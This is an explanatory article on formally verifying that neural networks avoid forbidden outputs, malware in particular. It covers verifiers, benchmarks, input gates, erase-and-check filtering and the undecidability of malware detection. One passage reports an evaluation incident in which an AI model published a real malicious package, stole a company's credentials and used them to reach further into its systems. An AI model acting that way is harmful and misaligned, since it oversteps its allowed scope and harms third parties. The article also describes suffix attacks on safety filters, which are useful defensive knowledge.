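# Verifying that a neural network never produces a forbidden output, such as malware, on allowed inputs

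## What the claim says and what would prove it

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves in a stated way on every input of a stated kind. Its methods come from the practice of proving ordinary programs correct. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces that practice to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short factorial routine works.

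The claims at issue here share one form. Someone fixes a set of inputs for which the claim is to hold, the allowed set A, and a set of outputs that must not occur for those inputs, the forbidden set F. With f for the function that the network computes, the property to check is:

for every x in A, f(x) is not in F.

An input in A whose output lies in F is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property. Proving the property is difficult mostly because it must hold for every input in A, and A is usually far too large to check one input at a time.

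### What a network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and applies a simple function, called the activation function, to each result. The most popular activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, and the trained network then computes its output by ordinary arithmetic.

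A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Its last layer produces one number per class, usually rescaled into probabilities, and the class with the largest number is the answer. A malware detector can use just two classes, malicious and benign.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last layer produces one number for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers are converted into probabilities for the next token. A surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs. If the program picks at random according to the probabilities, the same prompt can lead to different texts, and the property has to cover every possible one.

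Nobody can prove such a network correct outright, because nobody can write down what "correct" means. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) points out that anyone who could state mathematically when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network to recognise one. But people can often state a single thing that the network should or should not do, such as never producing certain outputs.

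### Malware as input and malware as output

Malware, taken loosely for now as software built to do harm, can stand at either end of a network.

When the malware is the input, the network is a classifier that reads a file and labels it. The property is that it never labels a malicious file benign, so A holds malicious files and F contains only the label "benign". Albarghouthi worries that a minor change to a malicious program's binary code might make the classifier pass it as safe. As in the dog example, A is hard to define, because anyone who could define the set of all malicious files would hardly need the classifier.

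A language model that reads a request and writes a program could output malware. The property to prove is that no request in the allowed set A leads to a program in F, the set of malicious programs. Here A can be easy to define (for example, every prompt below a certain length), but F is hard to define. A proof about a malware detector doesn't establish anything about what a language model will write, or vice versa.

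At least one AI model has already released malware on the public internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the files of the test's fictional company, the model found setup instructions naming a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It wrote a malicious package and published it under that name. Anthropic had told the model that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The package stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package took that company's credentials,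 and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which a model gained access to real organisations' systems. Someone who inspected a few hundred of those runs at random would very probably have found none of the six. Anthropic ran the test without the classifiers and monitoring it uses on its public models, and it says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, so the count doesn't measure how often a public product would do the same.

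### Testing and verification

Developers train and test networks on finite sets of examples and expect them to behave well on other inputs. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that for safety-critical systems, one may want a guarantee for every possible input. A test runs the network on one input. If the output lies in F, it is a counterexample and disproves the claim; otherwise, the test shows only that the network doesn't produce a forbidden output on that input.

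Bollig gives a network small enough to show the difference by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

With tidier weights in the same layout, the network returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. It is harder to tell what the network computes with these weights. Bollig lists three outputs: 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). The network seems to return approximately the larger input. So let A be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 100, and let F be all outputs that differ from the larger number by more than 1. All three tests pass, but the property is false, because the formula gives 107.9 for the inputs (100, 0).

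If A is restricted to pairs in which x₂ is at least as large as x₁, the third ReLU never receives a positive number, so it always outputs zero. The other two never receive a negative number, so they return their inputs unchanged, and the formula simplifies to 0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07. For inputs between 0 and 100, this value is at most 0.07 above x₂ and at most 0.69 below it. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

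A verifier is a program that attempts this kind of argument on networks far too large to check by hand. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. These are separate requirements. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, because it would never prove or refute anything.

Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by calculating with safe approximations. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* illustrates this with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, which makes €14.20. A shopper who rounds every price up to the next euro gets €16 and knows the true total is no higher, so €20 is certainly enough. If the shopper has only €15, the rounded sum raises a false alarm, because it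 exceeds the budget while the real bill does not. Rounding up to the next half euro takes slightly more work but gives exactly €15, which removes the false alarm.

A verifier's run ends in one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that no counterexample exists, and "refuted" means that the verifier has found one. "Unknown" provides no guarantee and covers every other outcome, such as a run that hits its time limit or a possible violation that the verifier can neither rule out nor confirm with an actual counterexample.

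### ACAS Xu

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Guy Katz and colleagues used 45 prototype networks from it to evaluate the verifier they introduced in *Reluplex* (2017). According to *Reluplex*, the networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of any nearby intruder, and issue an advisory. The advisory is either "clear of conflict", which lets the aircraft keep its course, or an instruction to turn.

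Each network has five inputs, five outputs (one score per advisory) and 300 ReLU neurons. The network issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually pick the highest. Under one of the properties, the network must never issue "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Here A describes that situation with a range for each of the five inputs, and F is the set of outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Both sets are defined by inequalities between a few numbers, so a machine can work with them directly.

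These networks are still a benchmark at the field's annual competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Four of the benchmark's ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, which makes 186 instances. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the tools had 116 seconds per instance, and three (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47. CORA left two instances unknown, and SobolBox left 29.

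So a quarter of the claims about these prototypes were false, and a specific flight situation refutes each one. These refutations are easy to trust because anyone can run the network on the reported input and look at the output. A verdict of "proved" can't be checked this way, so the user has to trust that the verifier's method is sound and that its programmers made no mistakes. The competition gives some reason for caution about programming mistakes. In its main track, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once, while Agate, an early implementation, did so 955 times.

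The organisers therefore award ten points for a correct verdict and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, is designed to catch tools that wrongly declare properties proved. It includes instances with planted counterexamples that standard search methods have difficulty finding. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want every "proved" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

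### Writing the property as a search

To hand a property to a verifier, someone has to write it in a language that the tool can read. The common one is VNN-LIB, and it states everything backwards. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample and asks whether one exists. The advisory property looks roughly like this, with invented bounds and without the line that gives the version number:

```
(declare-network advisor
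  (declare-input  X float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,5]))

; allowed set: a range for each input
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.3))
; ... and likewise for X[0,1] to X[0,4]

; forbidden set: output 0, "clear of conflict", scores lowest
(assert (and (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])
             (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,3]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4])))
```

The verifier looks for values of X that make all the assertions true at once. If such values exist, the query is satisfiable, which means some input in A produces an output in F and the property is false. If no such values exist, the query is unsatisfiable. This proves the property, because "no input in A produces an output in F" is equivalent to "every input in A produces an output outside F".

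The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and different tools ended up supporting incompatible dialects. It also lacked an exact definition of the mathematical problem that a query stands for. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies both the grammar and the definition, and formalises the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check its consistency. Version 1.0 could describe only one network with one input and one output, but a version 2.0 query can refer to several networks, or to the same network twice. Users can therefore ask whether a larger input always gives a larger output, or whether a retrained network still agrees with its earlier version. Queries can also put conditions on values inside a network. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 file.

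Version 2.0 also requires query writers to declare a number type, which matters for soundness. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after nearly every step, while many verifiers reason as if the network used exact real numbers. A property can hold for the exact function and fail for the rounded one. A query writer who declares the new type `real` explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be unsound. Roy and colleagues could have ruled out such verifiers, but they preferred to have the permission written into the query, where a reader can see it.

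Rounding can also undermine a refutation, because an output just inside the border of F may fall outside it when a different program runs the same network. In 2026 the competition's organisers began checking each reported input against A with no tolerance. If the input passes but its output misses F by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers no longer count the result as evidence against another tool that claims to have proved the property.

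## Describing the allowed inputs

To prove a property, a verifier needs A in a form it can calculate with. This was easy for ACAS Xu, where A was a range for each of five numbers. For a language model that must never write malware, A might be every request a user could type, or every request on a certain subject, and neither is a set of ranges. Several other ways of defining A fall between simple ranges and sets of requests like these. They tend to match the inputs people care about more closely than ranges do, but they also make verification harder.

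### Ranges of numbers

Verifiers handle ranges well because their calculations start from lower and upper limits on the inputs. Wide ranges can also cover every input a network is meant to handle. The cersyve benchmark, from the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, contains networks for control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state of the system. A is the whole bounded state space, and the property is, roughly, that every state the network marks as safe is safe and that the system never leaves those states. In 2026 three tools settled all 12 instances, proving the property for six and refuting it for six.

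A proof over ranges still relies on accurate inputs. If a faulty sensor reports a close intruder as distant, ACAS Xu gets an input outside the dangerous range and may issue "clear of conflict", which would be correct for the reported distance but not the real one.

Ranges are much less useful when no single number means anything on its own. A network receives a photograph as thousands of pixel values, and no choice of pixel ranges picks out only the photographs of a road that bends to the right. Letting every pixel take any value would include all of those photographs, but also pure noise. Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020) that verification over all possible pixel values always produces counterexamples, which experts reject because the images look nothing like what a camera sees.

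### Small changes to a known input

The usual remedy is to take an input that someone has already labelled and let A be the set of all inputs close to it. A classifier has local robustness if its answer stays the same throughout A. For images, "close" often means that no pixel value moves by more than a set amount. A is then again a range for each pixel, centred on its value in the labelled image, and the verifier can proceed as before.

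The size of the ball makes a large difference. Ladner and colleagues include results for classifiers of small photographs, each trained to withstand changes of a given size. One network, trained for changes of up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale, classifies 83.54% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct answer over the whole ball for 66.04%. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps classifies 57.19% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct answer for 35.49%.

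Small balls also make it possible to verify much larger networks. The competition includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers set during training), and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for that network. Some of these instances allow only one pixel to change.

A property that holds for every input in A still holds when A is shrunk, and is often easier to prove. But if A is shrunk too far, the property can become useless. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a robot's classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly, by a hundredth of a millimetre in one example. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 instances and refuted six. These proofs cover almost none of the pictures a working robot will take, because its camera moves more than that.

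### Images that a generator can draw

A generator network takes a few numbers and produces an image. Connecting its output to a classifier's input makes a single network whose inputs are those few numbers, so A can again be a set of ranges. One benchmark does this with handwritten digits. Its generator takes a digit and a description of how to slant it, and the property to verify is that the classifier still recognises every slanted version in a given region. Six tools settled all 72 instances, proving 64 and refuting eight.

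Another benchmark concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A generator draws each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. Verification tools checked whether the steering output stays close to that of a much simpler model. With only four inputs to cover, nine tools settled all 60 instances.

These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. A real photograph with a shadow or a puddle that the generator can't reproduce lies outside A. The generator may also produce an image that doesn't match its input. In a third benchmark, a generator receives a distance and produces an image, and another network estimates the distance from that image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The two best tools proved this for eight of 21 instances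 and refuted it for 12. Competition instances aren't a fair sample of generators, but the refutations show that a generator's inputs can be a poor description of its images.

### A condition that another network recognises

Cheng and colleagues wanted to define A by what an image shows. They studied a network developed by Audi that reads camera images and computes the next point and direction for a self-driving car to follow. One property was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. F can be written as a few inequalities on the output, but A is a set of images that people can recognise but can't describe as constraints on pixels.

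People labelled example images, and a small extra network, here called the recogniser, was trained on them to answer whether the road bends to the right. The recogniser reads the values in one of the last layers of the driving network, not the image itself. The verifier looks for a combination of values in that layer for which the recogniser answers "yes" and the driving network's output is forbidden. Every image produces some combination of values there, so if no such combination exists, no image that the recogniser accepts can lead to a forbidden output. The verifier can ignore all the earlier layers, which makes a very large network manageable.

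Searching every combination of neuron values is too cautious, because most of them never arise from a real image. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the training images, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, and searched only within those limits. The proof holds only as long as new images also stay within the limits, so a monitor has to check the layer's values while the car is driving and raise a warning when one falls outside.

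Cheng and colleagues used this method to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left on a right-hand bend, but they couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the recogniser did little better than chance. The researchers suspect this is because the network's last layers have already discarded information that doesn't affect steering.

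A recogniser can also make two kinds of error. If it outputs "yes" for a straight road, the proof only covers an extra image, but if it outputs "no" for a road that bends to the right, the proof leaves out an image that belongs in A. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability of such a miss and conclude that the guarantee is only statistical, with probability 1 − γ. Even this guarantee requires the network to behave safely on all the training images and γ to be estimated well. An estimate from one motorway may be wrong for a mountain road.

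### Lists, grammars and topics

You can change an image by a tiny amount, for example by making one pixel slightly brighter, but you can only change a word in a prompt by replacing it with a different one, such as "robot" with "human". For a language model, the set A of allowed inputs therefore consists of separate strings, which someone has to list, generate by rules or describe by meaning.

A finite list needs little mathematics. Someone runs the model on every prompt and inspects the output. If the model always picks the most probable token, one run settles each prompt for good. But changing a single letter of a listed prompt can take it off the list, and no list can be long enough to make up for this. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly 20 tokens long is

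32,000²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹⁰.

A list of a billion prompts would contain about one in 10⁸¹ of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, but a model that accepts any text has to respond to gibberish too.

A formal grammar is a set of rules for building strings, and it can define far more prompts than anyone could list. For example, the pattern "write a [language] script that [action] every [object]" generates 200,000 prompts from 20 languages, 50 actions and 200 objects. If the rules also allow "and then" followed by another action, any number of times, the allowed set A becomes infinite, but a program can still decide whether a prompt belongs to it. A company could build the grammar into a form with menus, so that users can't enter anything else. A proof over the grammar doesn't cover the same requests worded in other ways.

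Researchers have verified small text classifiers over sets much like this, in which each word of a sentence can be replaced by one of several substitutes. Ten words with five options each give almost ten million sentences, so the verifier has to treat them together. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) survey this work in *NLP Verification*. The non-probabilistic proofs they list cover networks of up to about a million parameters. They also point out that a substitution can change the correct answer. For instance, replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. If such a sentence stays in A with its old label, the verifier checks for the wrong answer.

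Many people would like A to be "all prompts on this topic", but that set is the hardest to define. Even a narrow topic has unclear boundaries. R-U-A-Robot, a dataset about chatbots that must admit to being machines, has 6,800 sentences related to the question "Are you a robot?", and 680 of them are labelled ambiguous. Someone therefore has to train a classifier to recognise the topic, and the proof doesn't cover any prompt the classifier misses, as with the bending road. Allowing every prompt would remove the need for a classifier, but it is hard to prove anything about so large a set. A later section describes a bound that does.

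### The safeNLP benchmark

The competition's safeNLP benchmark tries to use ranges of numbers to capture all inputs with roughly the same meaning. It uses R-U-A-Robot and a collection of medical questions from Reddit. In the first, a classifier has to recognise questions that should prompt the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. In the second, it has to recognise questions that call for the chatbot to avoid giving medical advice.

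The benchmark's creators first made variants of each sentence in the class to be recognised. They used simple rules to introduce typing errors and to change, drop or reorder words, and they used a language model called Vicuna to rephrase whole sentences. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, then turned each variant into a vector of 30 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. For each original sentence, A is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all its variants, which means a range for each of the 30 numbers.

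The tiny network under test passes the 30 numbers through one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and produces two scores, one per class. During training, a procedure searched the boxes for the points that the network handled worst, and the network was trained on those points as well. The property to verify is that the network assigns the right class to every point in the box.

There are 1,080 such properties, each with a 20-second limit. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, proving 418 and refuting 662. PyRAT came third, settling 1,047. Other tools had trouble even with a network this small. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 86 results, nnenum for 54 and Agate for 661.

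The network gets at least one point wrong in 61% of the boxes, even though its training was meant to prevent this. For ACAS Xu, such a counterexample describes a flight situation, but here it is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

### Vectors and sentences

Sentence-BERT turns any sentence into a vector, but it can't turn an arbitrary vector back into a sentence. Most points in a box in this vector space don't come from a sentence. If a verifier finds a misclassified point, the property is false for the box as a whole, but it may still hold for all the sentences whose vectors lie in the box. A proof that covers the whole box also covers all of those sentences.

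To estimate how many sentences such boxes contain, Casadio and colleagues generated thousands of new variants and counted how many fell inside different kinds of boxes. They also measured how many boxes the verifier ERAN could prove for an ordinarily trained network. The small and large cubes in the table extend 0.005 and 0.05 to each side of a sentence's vector. Each variant box encloses a sentence and altered versions of it. The altered versions come from word edits for R-U-A-Robot and from automatic rewriting for the medical questions.

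| Region used as A | R-U-A-Robot: variants inside | R-U-A-Robot: proved | Medical: variants inside | Medical: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cube around each sentence | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Large cube around each sentence | 38.47% | 0.00% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Variant box for each sentence | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |
| One box for the whole class | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% | 0.00% |

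The small cubes give the best verification results but are nearly useless because they contain so few of the variants. On the medical questions, ERAN proved almost 98% of the cubes, but all the cubes together contained only 10 of the 11,209 variants. A researcher who saw only the share of boxes proved would choose the small cubes, so Casadio and colleagues want researchers to also report how many variants the boxes contain.

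Variant boxes do better than large cubes of similar volume because they extend in the directions in which sentences vary. In the R-U-A-Robot experiment, they filled about 6 parts in 10²³ of the region spanned by the training sentences and still contained almost half of the new variants. That figure somewhat overstates how well the boxes cover new phrasings, because the new variants included the same kinds of word edits that had shaped the boxes. The same question asked in a completely different way may well fall outside them.

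Better training and stronger verifiers considerably raise the share of boxes that can be proved. For the medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of the variant boxes on a network trained against points inside them. But the boxes hadn't changed, so 71% of the variants were still outside them.

A tighter shape than a box would include less empty space. The ideal is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points, but computing it takes steeply more work as the number of dimensions grows. Seven points in 30 dimensions take on the order of 7¹⁵, or about five trillion, steps. Zonotopes, regions with slanted sides, are a compromise that is easier to compute. On the same network, the verifier CORA verified 55.73% of the medical regions when they were described as zonotopes and only 29.10% when they were described as boxes. But most leading verifiers don't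 accept zonotopes as input.

A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and one of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is a machine. If the vector for that sentence lies inside a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it.

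### Enforcing A at run time

A proof over A guarantees nothing about inputs outside A, so it protects users only if a gate in front of the network rejects those inputs or at least raises a warning. The set G of inputs that the gate admits must be a subset of A. Wrongly rejecting an input denies someone an answer, while wrongly admitting one lets the network run on it without any guarantee, and the output may not show that this has happened.

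How hard the gate is to build depends on the definition of A. If A is a set of ranges, the gate compares numbers with limits. If A is a list, it looks up the prompt, and if A is a grammar, it runs a parser. Even the safeNLP boxes allow an exact test, in which the gate computes a sentence's 30 numbers and checks whether they fall inside a proved box, although nobody can say in advance which sentences will pass. Generated images are harder to check, because the gate would have to search for generator inputs that reproduce a given photograph.

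When the allowed inputs are defined by topic, the gate is a classifier and will make mistakes. Casadio and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks correctly classified 93.57% of the R-U-A-Robot test sentences and 94.49% of the medical ones. A gate with either error rate would misjudge more than 50,000 of every million prompts. The error rate could be higher under deliberate attack, because someone who wants malware can keep rewording a request until the gate lets it through. safeNLP's creators suggest using verified classifiers as input filters for larger systems, which would at least make the gate's behaviour predictable inside the boxes where the proof holds.

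### Erase-and-check

Some attackers leave a harmful request intact but add a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes a filter classify it as harmless. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, an early filter with a certificate against this attack. A certificate is a proved statement about a network's outputs, together with the conditions under which it holds.

The gate uses an ordinary safety filter, which labels a prompt harmful or harmless. In the simplest version, the gate removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a set number d. It runs the filter on the original prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

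To prove this, suppose the filter labels a request P harmful, and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is P itself, so the gate rejects the prompt whichever tokens the attacker chose. With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the gate covers all 10⁹⁰ possible endings of 20 tokens by running the filter only 21 times per prompt.

The certificate depends entirely on the filter recognising P when nothing has been added to it. No theorem guarantees this, so developers have to measure it on sample requests. The certificate does not cover attacks that reword the request instead of adding to it. It also applies only to the gate's decision, so if the filter finds nothing wrong with a prompt, the model may still answer it with malware.

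The computation required grows quickly as the gate covers more kinds of attack. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the gate has to try every combination of removals. For a 100-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens, it has to check 166,751 versions. Checking more versions of a harmless prompt also makes a false alarm more likely. For example, "Write a keylogger detector" is a reasonable request, but removing the last word turns it into a request for a program that secretly records what someone types.

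## Describing the forbidden outputs, and why malware resists definition

A verifier also needs the forbidden set F in a form it can compute with, which is usually easy for a classifier. Suppose a malware detector gives each file a score b for "benign" and a score m for "malicious". It labels the file benign when b is at least as large as m, so F is the set of outputs with b − m ≥ 0. The verifier can check whether an output belongs to F with one subtraction, and it can combine this inequality with those that describe A.

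Some forbidden sets are just as easy to describe for text. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for leaks of private data by searching each response for 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of one company's emails. But nobody can write a search that determines whether a text contains malware.

### Undecidability

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can recognise every computer virus. A virus here is a program that infects other programs with a copy of itself, so the term covers only a part of malware. Suppose someone had a program D that reads the text of any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker could then write this:

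```
if D(this program) = "virus":
    stop
else:
    infect another program
```

If D returns "virus", the program stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Questions like this are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) concludes more broadly that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

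Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* derives the same result from the halting problem. Turing had proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any program P, we can build a new program that first runs P, redirecting everything it writes to a throwaway copy of the disk so that P can't infect a real file, and then infects a real file itself. The new program is a virus exactly when P stops, because otherwise it never reaches the last step. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist.

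The argument also works if the last instruction encrypts the disk or sends away the user's passwords. In 1953, H. G. Rice published the general theorem that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Deletes the user's files" is a semantic property, while "contains the word *delete*" is not. So even if everyone agreed on which behaviour counts as malicious, no algorithm could correctly decide, for every program, whether it is malicious.

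Defining F as all known malware plus every equivalent program doesn't help, because equivalence is also undecidable. Cohen showed this by constructing, for any proposed equivalence test, two programs that each run the test on the pair. If the test finds them equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it finds them different, they behave identically.

### Tests that remain possible

These proofs rule out a test that is right about every program, though narrower questions can still be decidable. For example, someone can check whether a program infects a file within its first million steps on a given input by running it for that many steps. But a program that waits until step 1,000,001 to infect a file would pass this test, and raising the limit would only make an attacker wait longer.

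Real computers have finite memory, so in theory even the unlimited question is decidable for them. If a program running without outside input returns the whole machine to an earlier state, it will repeat forever, so one could simulate it until it stops or repeats a state. Evans gives the example of a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory, which can be in 2¹³¹⁰⁷² different states, a number with 39,457 digits. Similarly, a language model with a length limit can write only finitely many programs, but that doesn't provide a practical way to list the malicious ones.

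Even finding disguised copies of a single known virus can be hard. Spinellis, a computer scientist, studied viruses of limited length that rewrite themselves as they spread. He constructed one that carries a logical formula. Each generation tries another combination of true and false values for the formula's variables and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. A detector that could always tell whether a program descends from the original virus could therefore be used to determine whether any combination makes the formula true. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and every known method of searching them takes impractically long in the worst case.

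Spinellis also points out that a detector could flag every program built like this virus, whatever formula it carries. Such a detector would be fast and would never miss a copy, but it would raise some false alarms. Similarly, a test for malware in general can reject every program that it can't prove harmless, much as the shopper in the first section rounded every price up. If F′ is the set of programs that the test rejects, then F lies inside F′, and a proof that the model never writes anything in F′ also covers F. By Rice's theorem, no test can perfectly separate harmful programs from harmless ones, so this test must reject some harmless programs. It would be useless if it rejected every program, even though it would then miss no malware.

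Another option is to restrict the language the model may write in. Rice's theorem concerns languages that can express any computation. If a language has no instruction that opens a file, no program in it can infect one, and a checker only has to confirm that the text is written in that language. A later section describes systems that do this.

### Authorisation and intent

A remote-administration program lets someone see another computer's screen, copy its files and run commands on it. A company's support staff may use one to repair employees' laptops. A thief who secretly installs the same program on a stranger's laptop can use it to spy and steal. The two copies can be identical down to the last byte. They differ in whether the laptop's owner agreed and what the person using the program intends, and neither fact is in the program's code.

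Better analysis can't solve this problem. A test that reads only the text must give identical texts the same label, so it mislabels either the company's copy or the thief's. This is true even of a ten-line program whose behaviour everyone fully understands, so the difficulty doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

Evans mentions a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages, which may be malware, an ad blocker that the computer's owner wants, or a nuisance that the user knowingly accepts in return for something else. Cohen ran into a similar problem with his own definition of a virus. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, meets his definition when it compiles a new version of itself, because it produces an altered copy of itself. Whether a program is a virus also depends on the computer. Spinellis cites a proof that any finite string of symbols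 is a virus for some machine.

The harm done by the malicious package on PyPI also depended on its environment. In the sealed simulation that Anthropic meant to build, the same package would not have reached any real company.

To account for context, F could contain pairs of a situation and a text. But the prompt is usually the model's only source of information about the situation, and anyone can type "I run the support desk". A company could check identities outside the model and restrict A to requests from its support staff. This would establish who is asking, but not what they will do with the program.

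The alternative is to leave intent out of the definition and forbid every program that gives remote control of a computer. Whether a program belongs to F then depends only on what it does, and a test that rejects all doubtful cases can catch every program in F. This also forbids the remote-control software that support staff use, so they have to get it elsewhere.

### Harmless parts of a harmful program

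Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. Each of its parts also appears in ordinary software. Backup tools go through every folder on a disk, privacy tools encrypt files, cleanup tools delete old copies, and almost any program can display a message. Someone could ask a language model for these four functions in four separate conversations and join them by hand.

A network can satisfy the property "for every x in A, f(x) is not in F" and still give a user all the parts of a malicious program, because the property applies to each output separately. The outputs f(x₁), f(x₂), f(x₃) and f(x₄) can each lie outside F while the program made from them lies inside it. To rule this out, F would have to include combinations of outputs. There are about 41 billion sets of four in a user's 1,000 past outputs, and the user may have taken some of the parts from a different model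 or a public website. Forbidding every part that could be useful in malware would mean forbidding ordinary code such as file encryption.

The harmful part may also already be on the computer. Cohen describes a compiler, designed by Ken Thompson, that recognises the source code of a system's login program and adds a back door for Thompson when compiling it. When the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it gives that version the same behaviour. The login program's source code is harmless, so reading it doesn't reveal the back door. If a language model wrote a harmless login program, this compiler could still add a back door to it. A short program that downloads a file and runs it raises the same difficulty, because the malicious code is on a server rather than in the model's output.

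### Oracles

In practice, evaluators replace F with an oracle, a decidable test that labels each finished output as forbidden or not. Wadhwa and colleagues require the oracle to be deterministic, so that the same text always gets the same label, and they accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen oracle. For a model that writes code, evaluators can choose among several kinds of oracle.

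| Oracle | How it works | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | Searches the text for known fragments | The same program with a few characters changed | A security article that quotes a fragment |
| Static analyser | Applies rules to the code without running it | Code that the program decrypts only when it runs | A backup tool that opens every file |
| Sandbox run | Runs the program in an isolated machine for a fixed time and records its actions | A program that waits, or that needs a particular input | An installer that changes system files |
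| Trained classifier | Computes a score and compares it with a threshold | Malware unlike the training examples | Unusual but harmless code |
| Language-model judge | Gives a language model the text and a written question about it, and always picks the most probable token | Malware with comments that describe it as an authorised test | A harmless program with alarming names in it |

Cohen illustrates how a small change to a virus can defeat a string match. Suppose every copy of a virus begins with the line 1234567, and a guard blocks any program that begins with that line. If the attacker changes the line to 123456, the guard lets the virus run. Matching short patterns can instead flag harmless files. Spinellis observes that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains any given pattern of four bytes. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns and about 18 billion positions on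 the disk where one could start, so each would appear around four times by chance.

Users can lower a classifier's threshold to reduce misses, but this increases false alarms, which can far outnumber the malicious programs when malware is rare. If one program in 10,000 is malicious and the oracle wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for every malicious program the model writes.

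Evaluators can also run several oracles and flag a program if any of them flags it. This misses only the malware that every oracle misses, but it includes every oracle's false alarms. It doesn't help with the remote-administration program, because no oracle has information about who will install it.

### What an oracle's errors do to a certificate

A verifier that works with an oracle can bound the probability that the model's output is flagged. The user wants a bound on the probability that the output is forbidden. To connect the two, note that every forbidden output is either flagged or not flagged:

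P(forbidden) = P(forbidden and flagged) + P(forbidden but not flagged).

Outputs that are both forbidden and flagged can't be more probable than flagged outputs in general, so

P(forbidden) ≤ P(flagged) + P(forbidden but not flagged).

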